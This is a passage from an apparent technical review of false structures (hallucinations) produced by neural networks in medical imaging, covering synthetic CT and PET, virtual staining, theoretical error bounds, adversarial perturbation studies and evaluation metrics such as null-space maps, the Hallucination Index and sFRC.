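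Kim and colleagues report a 40% reduction in misdiagnosis, but the figure appears to be the rise in Dice, which measures overlap rather than the number of patients misdiagnosed. They also chose test classes in which the original model had hallucinated, so the results do not show how often hallucinations occur. The method can protect only lesions that the detector finds. If the detector finds nothing unusual, the method uses the ordinary diffusion process.

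### CT from MRI for radiotherapy

Radiotherapy planners use CT to calculate dose because CT values indicate how strongly each tissue absorbs radiation. They also use MRI, which shows soft tissue better, and have to align the two scans. Generating the CT image from the MRI scan avoids the second scan and the alignment error. Planners use the generated image, called a synthetic CT, mainly to calculate dose.

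SynthRAD2025 tested networks that generate CT images from MRI of the head and neck, chest and abdomen. Rogowski and colleagues planned each treatment on the real CT image, recalculated the dose on the synthetic one, and counted the points where the two doses agreed within a combined tolerance of 2% and 2 mm. As a baseline, they used a body outline filled entirely with water, which has a CT value of 0 Hounsfield units (HU), compared with −1000 HU for air.

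| MRI-to-CT result | Average error | Photon dose agreement | Proton dose agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked entry | 64.8 HU | 98.3% | 84.0% |
| Lowest-ranked entry | 145.8 HU | 82.5% | 55.2% |
| Outline filled with water | 309.3 HU | 78.1% | 59.6% |

An image of uniform water, with no bones, lungs or organs, still achieves 78% agreement in dose for photons, the type of radiation used in most treatments. The top entry improved on this with 98.3%, but photon dose is a weak test of whether the anatomy is right. Proton dose is more sensitive because protons stop at a depth that depends on the tissue along their path, so an error in bone density can move the dose deeper or shallower. The lowest-ranked entry did worse than the water image on the proton test.

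The largest errors were in bone, in the lungs and where tissue meets air. The networks may not have caused all of them, because the real CT and MRI scans came from separate sessions and software had to warp the CT image to fit the MRI. Rogowski and colleagues also did not optimise their proton plans to withstand small errors, as a clinic might. None of the contest's 11 scores counted false or missing lesions. The anatomical scores covered only structures that a segmentation program had found in the real CT image, so they would not directly penalise an extra structure in the generated one.

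Commercial products have similar weak points. Aire, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Image‐based evaluation of a commercial AI synthetic CT generator*, tested an FDA-cleared product from TheraPanacea that uses GANs with cycle consistency. In 20 brain and 20 prostate patients, average soft-tissue values were within 50 HU of real CT, except in the tiny cochleae of the inner ear. Differences in bone reached 347 HU in the femoral heads and 455 HU in the sacrum, and values inside dental implants were about 9,000 HU too low. The brain patients had been given contrast agent before their MRI scans, and the company doesn't explicitly advise whether to use its software on such images.

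False structure also appears in clinical use. *Contouring practices and artefact management within a synthetic CT-based radiotherapy workflow* (Rossi, Emin and colleagues, 2024) examined a Philips product called MRCAT at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden. Many of the brain tumour patients had metal clamps in the skull from earlier surgery. Metal leaves a black gap in an MRI image, and MRCAT filled the gap with bone. The skull looked thicker than it was, and in some slices a separate piece of bone appeared inside the brain. MRCAT also left gaps in the skull where every MRI image clearly showed bone.

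The false bone can affect treatment even if the dose calculation barely changes. Planners at Karolinska limit the target to brain tissue, which software outlines on the synthetic CT. False bone next to the tumour therefore removes real brain from the target, in a region where glioblastoma cells are known to spread. Rossi and colleagues measured 20 of these artifacts and extended the target towards the bone by 3.5 mm, their average maximum thickness. Some artifacts were probably thicker than this average, but later scans of 10 patients showed acceptable coverage of the target.

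Average scores barely reflected this problem. In Rossi and colleagues' comparison, target outlines based on synthetic and real CT had a Dice coefficient of 0.94. *Clinical validation of MR‐generated synthetic CT by MRCAT for brain tumor radiotherapy* found an average error of 38 HU for the same product in standard treatments. The top SynthRAD entry had an error of 64.8 HU, although that contest covered harder parts of the body.

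*Synthetic CT artifacts in MR‐only brain radiotherapy* describes a product that uses an atlas of earlier scans instead of a neural network, and it also confused bone, air and soft tissue. Planners can often work around an error when they know where to expect it. In *Metal artifact reduction for 3 T MRI-only prostate radiotherapy*, synthetic CT images of patients with artificial hips had wrong values around the metal. The planners left the values uncorrected and kept the beams away from those areas. *Clinical implementation of patient-specific quality assurance for synthetic computed tomography* (Nella, Tanadini-Lang and Dal Bello, 2025) describes an automated check used at University Hospital Zurich to catch large errors. A patient whose image fails the check gets a real CT scan.

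### PET from MRI or CT

PET is expensive and exposes the patient to radiation, so researchers have tried to generate PET images from MRI or CT. Xia and colleagues consider the generated images unreliable in many conditions because disease can alter function before structure.

Suppose 100 patients have MRI scans that look the same in every relevant way, and 30 of them would have an abnormal PET scan. A network that always generates a normal PET image is wrong for those 30. A diffusion model that has learned the correct distribution generates an abnormal image 30% of the time, but the MRI scans don't show which patients should get one. On average, it gives abnormal images to 9 of the 30 patients who should have them and to 21 of the other 70. It therefore misses 21 abnormalities and adds 21 false ones, for a total of 42 wrong images. That is 12 more than the network that always generates a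 normal image, even though the diffusion model's outputs match the population.

Xia and colleagues give the example of a realistic PET image, generated from MRI, that shows too much glucose uptake in the temporoparietal region of the brain. They warn that this error could lead to a misdiagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. Alzheimer's usually reduces uptake there, so the error could hide the disease.

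Some diseases change both structure and function, so a network could still learn the connection and predict a PET result from MRI better than chance. But all the patient information in its output would already be in the MRI scan, so a doctor who treated the generated PET image as a second test would be counting the same evidence twice. Xia and colleagues add that the hoped-for savings in cost and radiation remain largely unproven in robust clinical trials.

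### Synthetic contrast and virtual stains

The same difficulty arises when a network replaces an injected contrast agent. In contrast-enhanced mammography, the patient receives iodine, and the scanner combines low-energy and high-energy X-ray images to show where the iodine has collected. *Lesion-Aware Generative Artificial Intelligence for Virtual Contrast-Enhanced Mammography in Breast Cancer* (2025) describes Seg-CycleGAN, which generates the combined image from the low-energy one alone. Its training includes added losses that compare only the tumour areas marked in the training images. This should make the network preserve tumours that are visible in the low-energy image. The network cannot reveal a tumour that only the iodine would show, and finding such tumours is a main reason for giving iodine.

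Virtual staining applies image translation to microscope images of tissue. Pathologists routinely use the H&E stain, which shows the shapes of cells, and add immunohistochemistry (IHC) when they need to see which cells contain a particular protein. Networks can generate the IHC image from the H&E one, which would save tissue and laboratory work. Matched pairs of H&E and IHC images are hard to obtain, so most methods build on CycleGAN, according to *From Pixels to Pathology* (2025). Without pixel-by-pixel alignment, it is hard to ensure that the generated image keeps the tissue structure.

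Some virtual staining methods penalise changes in structure, which helps keep cells in place. But a network can preserve every cell's outline and still colour the wrong cells. If the stain guides the choice of a cancer drug, the patient could get the wrong treatment. Feature-distance detectors compare the network's internal features with those from trusted examples to flag virtual stains that may be unreliable.

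### Attenuation maps and the case for auxiliary uses

Xia and colleagues think image translation is better suited to supporting tasks, such as generating a CT-like image for attenuation correction in a combined PET/MRI scanner. The scanner measures the tracer distribution itself, and the software uses the generated image only to correct for radiation the body absorbed. An error in the generated image still changes the brightness of the measured PET data.

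A small error in the map has only a small effect on the PET correction. PET detects pairs of photons that leave the body in opposite directions, and the chance that neither is absorbed or scattered falls exponentially with the amount of tissue along their shared line. Dense bone weakens this signal by roughly 17% per centimetre and soft tissue by roughly 10%. If a map contained 3.5 mm of false bone, like the artifacts at Karolinska, the correction along a line through it would be wrong by less than 3%. A radiologist who saw the same false bone in a diagnostic CT image might think the skull was diseased. Larger errors in the map, such as air in place of a wide section of bone, would do more harm.

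*DREAM*, a preprint by Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025), explains that PET/MRI and SPECT-only scanners have no built-in CT, and that a separate CT scan adds radiation that may be hard to justify. Some networks therefore correct for attenuation by turning the uncorrected PET or SPECT image directly into a corrected one, without an attenuation map. Because these networks generate the image that the doctor reads, nothing limits a local error to a few per cent. The false brain abnormality and the hidden perfusion defect in the DREAM report both came from networks of this type.

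## Estimating how much false detail a scan protocol allows

How much detail a network has to fill in depends on the scan protocol and on how much patients vary. A tester can estimate this before choosing a network, and it makes sense to do so because if the protocol leaves too much of the image undetermined, no network can be accurate for every patient.

The estimate starts from the feasible set, which contains all realistic images that fit a given measurement to within the noise. In the notation used so far, Iagaru and colleagues define it as

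F(y) = {x in M : ‖y − Ax‖ < ε}

where M is the set of realistic images, such as all possible brain scans, and ε is the largest plausible noise. The diameter of the feasible set is the largest distance between any two images in it. In the two-pixel example, the feasible set contains both the healthy image (5, 5) and the lesion image (9, 1). They differ by 4 in each pixel, which puts them √(4² + 4²) = 5.66 apart.

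Suppose a and b are the two images that lie farthest apart in a feasible set, and the software returns an image z. The triangle inequality says that going from a to b by way of z cannot be shorter than going directly:

‖a − b‖ ≤ ‖a − z‖ + ‖z − b‖

The two terms on the right are the errors for patient a and patient b. They add up to at least the diameter, so one of them must be at least half the diameter. In the two-pixel example, one of the two patients gets an image that is wrong by at least 2.83. This is true of any method, since z can be any image. The bound also applies to the average errors of a diffusion model, which produces its output at random, because the model draws from the same distribution for both patients and the inequality still holds after averaging.

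Only the image (7, 3) keeps the error to 2.83 for both patients, but no patient looks like that. Software that returns one of the two realistic images has an error of 5.66 for the other patient.

The worst-case kernel size is the largest diameter the feasible set can have for any measurement ("kernel" is another word for null space). Every method's worst error is at least half this size. If a method's output is always realistic and always agrees with the measurement to within the noise, then the output and the patient's true image both belong to the feasible set, so neither the error nor any false detail can be larger than the kernel size. This upper limit does not apply to a plain U-Net or to a product that enhances finished images, because neither has to agree with the measurement.

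### When a network gives one patient another's lesion

Gottschling, Antun and colleagues (2020), in *The troublesome kernel*, worked out when a network that reconstructs a detail correctly in one image will also add it to an image that lacks it. Let x be an image without the detail and x + d the same image with it. Suppose that

- the detail changes the noiseless measurement by at most δ,
- the network reconstructs x + d with an error of at most δ, and
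- any change in the measurement changes the network's output by at most L times as much.

If the scanner now measures x, with noise of up to δ, the network's output lies within (1 + 2L)δ of x + d. This is because the two measurements differ by at most 2δ, with up to δ from the detail and up to δ from the noise. The two outputs therefore differ by at most 2Lδ, and the network's original error adds at most another δ.

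In the two-pixel example with a weak second detector, the lesion changes the reading by 0.08. If a very stable network, with L = 1, reconstructs the lesion patient to within 0.08, its output for the healthy patient must lie within 0.24 of (9, 1), so the healthy patient's image shows the lesion almost unchanged. If the network is accurate for the healthy patient instead, the same argument shows that it erases the lesion from the lesion patient's image.

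Gottschling and colleagues demonstrated the effect on a simulated brain scan at an acceleration factor of 5. They trained a network to reconstruct a brain image into which they had pasted drawings of Mickey Mouse and a thumb. The thumb clearly changed the scan's measurements, but Mickey Mouse had no visible effect on them. When the network then reconstructed the same brain without the drawings, it added Mickey Mouse but not the thumb. The researchers chose the training image to produce this result, so the experiment confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how often ordinary training triggers it.

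To reconstruct both patients to within 0.08, a network's output has to change by at least 5.66 − 0.16 = 5.50 when the reading changes by 0.08, an amplification of about 69. Noise of that size in the reading can then make a lesion appear or disappear. Gottschling and colleagues call this the accuracy-stability trade-off and illustrate it with three networks trained on the same images, with no noise, a little noise or a lot of noise in the measurements. The network trained without noise was the most accurate and the least stable, while the one trained with the most noise was the least accurate and the most stable.

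Good test results don't rule out transferred details. Gottschling and colleagues proved that, for any network that does well on a finite set of images, there are larger sets containing those images in which the network adds a false detail to every new image. The finite set can include both the training and test scans. Each image in these larger sets can be identified from its noiseless measurement, so a method designed for the set could reconstruct all of them correctly. A small diameter therefore doesn't show that a particular network avoids adding false details. But the proof builds each set around the network's weaknesses, and it gives no reason to think that images of real patients form such a set.

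### Why stable models also add false detail

Developers often add noise to the training data to make a network more stable, but according to Iagaru and colleagues, this does not protect against hallucinations. Let η be any size less than half the diameter of the feasible set. If the network's output stays within η of some image z despite noise, then at least one patient who fits the measurement has a true image more than η from z, and the network gives that patient a false detail.

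Iagaru and colleagues prove the same for a method that always agrees with the measurement but whose possible outputs all lie within η of each other. For example, a network that returns (5, 5) on every run has no spread in its outputs, even though the data do not rule out a lesion. The result does not apply to the ideal diffusion model from the earlier example because its outputs, (5, 5) and (9, 1), lie 5.66 apart.

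Iagaru and colleagues count a false detail as a hallucination only if every output for the measurement is close to the image with that detail. This definition excludes a lesion that a diffusion model gives a healthy patient in one run out of ten, but a radiologist who receives that run still sees a lesion that isn't there.

Iagaru and colleagues describe their result as the inevitable transfer of "small" details, but "small" means less than half the diameter, and a detail of that size could be a whole lesion. No choice of network lowers this limit, but a hospital can lower it by measuring more or reducing the noise. Narrowing the set of possible images also lowers it, but this is legitimate only if the excluded images cannot occur.

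### Computing the diameter from sample scans

Nobody can list every realistic image, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from a sample of scans:

1. Simulate the scanner's noiseless reading of every image in the sample.
2. For each measurement of interest, mark the images whose simulated reading differs from it by less than the noise limit. These form the approximate feasible set.
3. Compute the distance between any two images that share a feasible set.
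4. For each measurement, report the largest of these distances.

Their Algorithm 1 uses the simulated readings to carry out steps 2 and 3, and Algorithm 2 carries out step 4. A person then looks at the two images farthest apart, because the same distance could come from a lesion or from a harmless difference in brightness. Iagaru and colleagues measure distance only within a small region of the image, so that averaging over the whole image doesn't hide a lesion.

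The method doesn't need a formula for A if the sample already contains matched pairs of images and measurements, so in principle it can be used for modality synthesis. A tester could look for patients whose MRI scans match to within the noise but whose PET scans differ.

As a first check, Iagaru and colleagues enlarged low-resolution images of handwritten digits with three copies of a network, each trained at a different noise level. The copy trained without noise produced no hallucinations in the first 100 test images. The other two did, and the one trained with more noise produced more, as expected from the worst-case kernel size, which grows with the noise level.

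The algorithms were harder to apply to MRI. The researchers simulated single-coil measurements at an acceleration factor of 8 for more than 16,500 fastMRI brain slices, but found no two slices with nearly the same measurements. Even the closest pairs differed by more than noise, as shown by a standard U-Net that could still reproduce details present in only one of the two slices. Without a pair to compare, the algorithms could not produce an estimate for any of the scans.

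They therefore made pairs artificially. The brain's central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, is in nearly the same place in most people, so they could replace it in one patient's slice with another patient's. They kept only the part of the change that the scanner cannot measure, then blended the edges. This gave 2,000 pairs of different images with almost the same measurements. They kept 1,686 after dropping pairs whose measurements differed too much, those with a reconstruction that did not fit its measurement, and those whose two reconstructions were too far apart for the size of the change.

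The U-Net's worst error on these pairs was usually more than half the distance between the two images, but of the same order of magnitude. To reach that limit, the network would have had to return the average of the two ventricles, but it usually returned something that matched neither. Some errors were larger than the whole distance, which does not contradict the upper limit because the two images are only a tiny part of the real feasible set.

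These results support using half the distance as a rough guide to how large errors can get, but they provide little evidence about real scanners. Using a single coil made the images more ambiguous than they would be in a hospital. The researchers also selected pairs that the U-Net could hardly tell apart, so the 1,686 pairs cannot be used to estimate an error rate.

With the same kind of edit, Iagaru and colleagues could add a cyst of the pineal gland, or add and remove blood vessels, without the change showing in the U-Net's image. But a mass left a clear trace in the measurements, so removing the measurable part substantially changed how the mass looked. Whether a protocol is safe therefore depends on the kind of lesion, and a tester needs a separate estimate for each kind that matters.

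The automatic search did work on satellite images, where the task was to sharpen pictures by a factor of four. Each blurred pixel depended only on nearby sharp ones, so Iagaru and colleagues could cut 179 image pairs into more than 100,000 small patches and compare those, which made near-matches much easier to find. The same approach should work for software that sharpens CT images, such as SRGAN. It will not work directly for MRI reconstruction, because every k-space sample depends on the whole image.

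### How the estimate can mislead

The estimated diameter can be too small but not too large, as long as the sample images are realistic and the noise limit is right, so a large estimate is good evidence against a protocol. Iagaru and colleagues proved that the estimate rises towards the true value as the sample grows, provided that the sampling can reach every kind of image in M. In the two-pixel world, a sample of healthy patients contains only (5, 5), so the estimate is 0. Adding one patient with the lesion raises it to 5.66. A small estimate is weak evidence in a protocol's favour, because a hospital's archive may have no example of a rare tumour, and the estimate then leaves that tumour out.

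The estimate also depends on the noise limit ε, and Iagaru and colleagues did not know the right value for accelerated MRI. Their theory assumes that noise never exceeds ε, but the usual Gaussian model of scanner noise has no maximum, so the tester has to pick a cut-off. A lower cut-off excludes more images and makes any protocol look safer. In the example with the weak detector, the lesion changes the reading by 0.08, and two images can share a feasible set if their readings differ by less than 2ε. A tester who sets ε at 0.1 therefore finds a diameter of 5.66, while one who sets it at 0.03 finds 0.

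The diameter also doesn't depend on how common a lesion is, so it is 5.66 whether one patient in ten has the lesion or one in 10,000. But a network that always returns (5, 5) is expected to be wrong for 1,000 of 10,000 patients in the first case and for one in the second. To compare protocols by expected harm, a tester also needs to know how often each lesion occurs among the patients the hospital scans.

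### Small changes in the measurements

Researchers have also tested networks for instability directly by making small changes to the measurements. The best-known early study is *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs of AI*, by Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020). As Gottschling and colleagues recount, it searched for the small perturbations that did the most damage and tested whether networks could reconstruct small details that were absent from their training data. It also found that giving a network more measurements than it had trained on does not always improve the image, though it does with standard methods. A hospital that plans to slow down an accelerated protocol to collect more measurements for safety should therefore check that the network's images improve.

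Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026), in *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, tried to make networks draw a specific false structure. They took fastMRI scans of knees and brains and two pretrained networks, a U-Net and an unrolled network called E2E-VarNet. For each scan, a computer searched for a tiny change to the raw data that would put a short white line in the middle of the reconstructed image and leave the rest alone. The changes were invisible in simple images made from the raw data without a network, where SSIM between the original and altered versions rounded to 1.00. The networks' reconstructions of the same data differed much more:

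| Scans | Network | SSIM between the two reconstructions | Normalised error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knee, single coil | U-Net | 0.95 | 0.17 |
| Knee, several coils | U-Net | 0.82 | 0.23 |
| Knee, several coils | E2E-VarNet | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Brain, several coils | U-Net | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Brain, several coils | E2E-VarNet | 0.98 | 0.10 |

Buğday and colleagues judge the attack highly successful because the search almost always ended with a negligible mismatch between the altered reconstruction and the intended one. That evidence is indirect, however. A short line should barely affect SSIM, so the value of 0.68 in the table suggests that the U-Net's brain images often changed well beyond the line. A radiologist would probably notice damage on that scale. The E2E-VarNet brain images hardly changed overall, which is closer to what a convincing hallucination would produce.

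Buğday and colleagues conclude that hallucinations can easily arise from noise alone. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because a computer chose each change to do as much harm as possible. Random noise spreads over all the measurements. With 100,000 of them, only about 1/300 of its strength typically points in any one direction, including a harmful one. The networks may have many harmful directions, so this doesn't prove they are safe. Measuring the risk from noise requires testing them with random noise.

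Gottschling and colleagues found that, at a sampling rate of 33%, ordinary random noise caused a network called DeepMRI-net to remove a feature from an image. They also tested AUTOMAP, a network that learns the whole path from raw data to image. Its images broke down visibly, but the noise in that test was not ordinary, since its average came from worst-case perturbations for a different image. They write in their abstract that hallucinations, if they occur, "are not rare events", but in the theorem they base this on, they prove only that the probability is greater than zero, so it could still be one in a billion.

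Researchers also have not reached a consensus on whether older methods are safer. Gottschling and colleagues argue that methods with a hand-written prior typically avoid these failures when the scan meets certain mathematical conditions. Buğday and colleagues point to conflicting experiments, some of which found the older methods just as vulnerable. Testers therefore need to run the same perturbations on the hospital's current reconstruction method to tell whether the network has made things worse.

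### The cost of realistic images

A network that produces realistic images must have a larger error on average. Suppose again that one patient in ten has the lesion. The U-Net trained on squared error returns (5.4, 4.6) for everyone. Its squared error is 0.32 for a healthy patient and 25.92 for a patient with the lesion, for an average of 2.88. The ideal diffusion model gives the wrong image for 18% of patients, and each wrong image has a squared error of 32, so its average is 5.76, exactly twice the U-Net's. In 2018, Blau and Michaeli showed that perfect realism never requires more than doubling the minimum mean squared error.

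*Looks Too Good To Be True* (Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues, 2024) proves a related result, that the error of a perfectly realistic estimator has at least twice the uncertainty that the measurement left about the true image. The paper measures uncertainty by entropy power, which is the variance of Gaussian noise that would be equally unpredictable. An estimator is perfectly realistic if, for each measurement, its outputs have the same distribution as the true images of all patients with that measurement. The output and the patient's true image are then two independent draws from one distribution. The factor of two follows because the entropy power of the difference between two independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers.

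Less realistic estimators can do better. If P is the divergence between the two distributions (0 for perfect realism) and d is the number of pixels, the minimum uncertainty is at least η times what the measurement left, where

η = 2t − √((2t − 1)² − 1), with t = e^(2P/d)

This factor falls from 2 at perfect realism towards 1 as P grows. It falls quickly at first, reaching about 1.53 at a divergence of 0.05 per pixel. In experiments on filling in and sharpening images, algorithms with more realistic output also hallucinated more.

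This definition of realism requires much more than each image looking like a real scan. A network that returns (5, 5) for everyone produces a believable image every time, but it isn't perfectly realistic in this sense because it never shows the lesion. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that every product with sharp images has doubled its uncertainty. Entropy power also doesn't reflect constant errors, so it stays the same if a network makes every image too bright by the same amount.

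Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues want developers to know about the trade-off so that they can put safety ahead of visual quality. But a less realistic image is not necessarily safer for finding lesions. The U-Net has half the diffusion model's average squared error and invents no convincing lesions, but it hides all the real ones because its images show a difference of 0.8 between the pixels for every patient, while a real lesion makes a difference of 8.

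## Testing a model against reference scans

The limits in the previous section apply to every network that works from the same measurements. A tester can find out what a particular network does within those limits by comparing its output with reference scans, as the fastMRI organisers did. This gives an error at every pixel. Whether a small false structure affects the test result depends on how the tester summarises those errors.

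### Why whole-image scores miss small structures

Most papers report PSNR and SSIM. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the mean squared error (MSE) on a logarithmic scale on which higher is better:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(MAX² / MSE)

Here MAX is the largest possible pixel value. Suppose an image of 256 × 256 pixels has values from 0 to 1, and a network's typical error is 0.03 everywhere. The MSE is 0.0009 and the PSNR is 30.5 decibels. A second network leaves slightly less noise, with a typical error of 0.029, but it also adds a false lesion of 8 × 8 pixels that is too bright by 0.2. The lesion covers 0.1% of the image and adds only 0.00004 to the MSE. The second network's PSNR is 30.6 decibels, so it scores higher than the first.

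SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure inside a small sliding window, often 7 × 7 pixels, and averages the results. The false lesion touches 196 of the 62,500 window positions. Even if the similarity in all 196 fell from 1 to 0, the average would fall by only 0.003.

The same thing happens with real images. In the abdominal CT example from Kc and colleagues, both PSNR and SSIM improved when SRGAN sharpened the low-resolution image, even though SRGAN had added a second loop of bowel and a plaque-like spot.

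One remedy is to give small structures the same weight as large ones. In *Problems in Assessing AI Image Quality*, Kachelrieß uses a general-purpose segmentation program to outline every structure in the reference, then computes the error inside each outline separately. In one chest CT scan, a denoising network increased the error relative to the noisy input in about 530 of 15,547 outlined regions (3.4%). A denoiser should reduce errors, so these regions are worth inspecting. The method is better at finding removed structures than invented ones, because an invented lesion has no outline of its own in the reference and its error is averaged over whatever larger region it falls in.

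### Null-space hallucination maps

An error map shows where an image is wrong but not why. Bhadra and colleagues isolate the errors that come from the prior. Let x be the true image, x̂ the network's output, and A⁺ the pseudoinverse of A, which reconstructs an image from the measurements without any prior. The part of an image that the scanner doesn't measure is

x_null = x − A⁺Ax

For single-coil MRI, this takes three steps: Fourier transform the image, set every frequency that the scanner sampled to zero, and transform back. The hallucination map compares this part of the output with the same part of the true image:

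map = 1(x̂_null) ⊙ (x̂_null − x_null)

The symbol ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and 1(·) equals 1 wherever x̂_null is not zero and 0 elsewhere. A companion map, A⁺Ax̂ − A⁺y, shows where the output disagrees with the measured data without requiring the true image.

Bhadra and colleagues tested whether the null-space map separates the two causes of error. They added a distortion called phase noise to their simulated measurements, and it produced the same false structure in images from all three reconstruction methods. The structure appeared in the ordinary error map but not in the null-space map, so a developer would know that retraining the network was unlikely to remove it.

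The raw map still contains a lot of harmless texture. To pick out coherent structures, the researchers smoothed it, kept the brightest 5% of pixels and dropped any region smaller than 100 pixels. They chose these settings by judgement and did not suggest they were optimal. A cut-off at the top 5% marks something in almost every image, however good the network is, so the marked area can't be used as a hallucination rate. The size limit can also remove small lesions, since 100 pixels cover a 10 × 10 mm square at 1 mm resolution.

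The marked regions can still show how bad the worst errors are. Inside them, the U-Net trained on adults had a median SSIM of 0.84 on adult scans and 0.75 on children's scans. A method with a hand-written prior had medians of 0.71 and 0.73, so the U-Net's advantage fell from 0.13 on adult scans to 0.02 on children's.

A tester needs both the true image and the system matrix A, and a hospital testing a commercial product may not have access to the matrix. Even if it does, decomposing the matrix of a full-size scanner can take more memory than a computer has. Bhadra and colleagues point to iterative and randomised methods that approximate the result.

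### The Hallucination Index

Tivnan, Yoon and colleagues (2024) argue in *Hallucination Index* that null-space maps also fail for pure denoising. If a scanner measures every pixel and only adds noise, A has no null space, so the map is blank even when a network turns a cluster of noise into a lesion.

Their index compares two distributions of images. The first, p, contains the network's outputs when the same object is measured again and again with fresh noise. The second, q, contains the true image with noise added and no network involved. The noise in q has to match the noise visible in the outputs, so that noise alone doesn't count against the network. The index is the Hellinger distance between them:

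H = √(1 − ∫ √(p(x) q(x)) dx)

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Tivnan and colleagues approximate both as Gaussian. For a single pixel, if both distributions have standard deviation σ and their means differ by Δ, this gives

H = √(1 − exp(−Δ² / 8σ²))

Suppose the true value is 100 and the network's outputs average 104. If they vary with a standard deviation of 2, H is 0.63. If the standard deviation is only 0.5, H is 1.00, although the average error is 4 in both cases. The index depends heavily on how noisy the output is. Tivnan and colleagues acknowledge that the index is always 100% for a model purported to produce noiseless images, which makes it useless for comparing two such models.

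They tested the index on simulated electron microscope images of brain tissue, with 64 noisy measurements of each image. As a diffusion model removed more noise, the mean squared error fell and the index rose. They conclude that more aggressive denoising causes more hallucination. That may be true, but part of the index's rise follows from its formula. The reference becomes less noisy at each step, so any remaining error counts for more.

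*On hallucinations in AI-generated content for nuclear medicine imaging (the DREAM report)* (2025), an earlier version of the position paper by Xia and colleagues, extends the index to other kinds of model by adjusting the added noise to the output's signal-to-noise ratio. It describes the index as well suited to false lesions because a few very bright voxels (3D pixels) change the tail of the distribution. But if the distributions are histograms of voxel values, a false lesion that fills 0.1% of an otherwise perfect image raises the index from 0 to only about 0.02. A histogram also stays the same if a lesion moves to the wrong organ.

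Kc and colleagues calculated the Hellinger distance for four paediatric brain images. It averaged 0.264 for images made from all the MRI data, 0.233 for a plain inverse transform of a third of the data, and 0.230 for a U-Net given the same third. A lower distance is supposed to mean a better image, so the full scans scored worst. The differences are about as large as the variation between images and could be due to chance, but a useful score would have been clearly lowest for the full scans.

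### How scanning Fourier ring correlation works

sFRC, the patch-by-patch method from Kc and colleagues, uses Fourier ring correlation (FRC), which measures how well two images agree at each level of detail. All frequencies of about the same fineness form a ring in the Fourier transform, and for each ring

FRC = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² · Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the transforms of the two patches, the star marks a complex conjugate, and the sums run over all points in the ring. Suppose a ring has only two points, with values 3 and 4 in the reference. If the output has values 4 and 3, the correlation is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Changing the second output value to −3 reduces the correlation to 0.

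For CT, Kc and colleagues used patches of 64 × 64 pixels, which cover about 31 mm. The correlation is usually high for coarse detail and falls as the detail gets finer. They recorded the frequency at which it drops to 0.5. sFRC flags the patch if that frequency is at or below the hallucination threshold of 0.33 cycles per mm, or detail that repeats every 3 mm.

For example, a patch's correlation with the reference might be 0.97 at 0.10 cycles per mm, 0.82 at 0.20, 0.60 at 0.28 and 0.40 at 0.32. The correlation falls to 0.5 at about 0.30 cycles per mm, which is below the threshold of 0.33, so sFRC flags the patch. A patch whose correlation falls to 0.5 at 0.40 cycles per mm passes, even if its finest details are wrong.

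The thresholds are set for the middle frequencies. The network should get the coarsest quarter of the frequencies right because the low-resolution input still contained them, and noise dominates the finest ones even in two scans of the same patient. The patch size is also intermediate, because patches of 96 pixels or more contained so much correct anatomy that errors were averaged away, and patches of 32 pixels or less caused too many false alarms.

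To tune the hallucination threshold, the researchers consulted a medical officer and earlier papers, then marked three kinds of error in five of SRGAN's CT images: plaque-like spots, indentations and distorted small structures. The general rule is to set the threshold just above the highest crossing frequency among the marked patches. They started at 0.25 and raised the threshold in steps of 0.01 to 0.35, where sFRC detected almost all the marked errors. They then lowered it to 0.33, where sFRC still detected some of each kind.

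For MRI, the researchers had no expert markings and tuned sFRC on one image until its flags overlapped as much as possible with a null-space hallucination map. This gave patches of 48 × 48 pixels, a correlation threshold of 0.75 and a hallucination threshold of 0.16 cycles per pixel.

### What sFRC flagged

The CT test is the earlier comparison of smooth-filter scans, the kind SRGAN was trained on, with sharp-filter scans, using 12,032 patches of each. SR-WGAN is a second GAN with a different training loss. The MRI test used four paediatric images (196 patches) and the adult-trained U-Net from Bhadra and colleagues.

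| Scans | Method | PSNR | SSIM | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth filter | Bicubic interpolation | 33.9 | 0.904 | 36.8% |
| CT, smooth filter | SRGAN | 36.7 | 0.945 | 451 (3.7%) |
| CT, smooth filter | SR-WGAN | 39.9 | 0.970 | 502 (4.2%) |
| CT, sharp filter | Bicubic interpolation | 32.9 | 0.818 | 39.0% |
| CT, sharp filter | SRGAN | 33.7 | 0.860 | 787 (6.5%) |
| CT, sharp filter | SR-WGAN | 36.1 | 0.878 | 901 (7.5%) |
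| MRI, all data | Inverse transform | 30.5 | 0.96 | 2 (1.0%) |
| MRI, 2x | Inverse transform | 29.2 | 0.95 | 22 (11.2%) |
| MRI, 3x | Inverse transform | 27.7 | 0.92 | 60 (30.6%) |
| MRI, 3x | Hand-written prior | 28.1 | 0.93 | 42 (21.4%) |
| MRI, 3x | U-Net | 28.2 | 0.93 | 43 (21.9%) |

SR-WGAN had better PSNR and SSIM than SRGAN with both filters, yet sFRC flagged more of its patches. A gain of 2 to 3 decibels in PSNR is therefore not evidence of fewer false structures. The extra flags don't prove that SR-WGAN produces more false structures, because Kc and colleagues had tuned the thresholds on SRGAN's errors and say the increase could be due to false alarms. SR-WGAN's higher rate on sharp images may also have little to do with unfamiliar data, because the paper is inconsistent about which filter was used for the model's training images.

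Bicubic interpolation has by far the highest flag rate in CT, although it only blends neighbouring pixels and can't invent a loop of bowel. sFRC flags it because blurred patches correlate poorly with sharp ones. sFRC also flagged most patches in images with ordinary noise, blur or geometric distortion. A flag therefore means that detail doesn't match the reference, and someone has to look at the patch to see whether the method invented, removed or merely blurred something. Flag rates are most informative for comparing the same network under two conditions, such as two filters.

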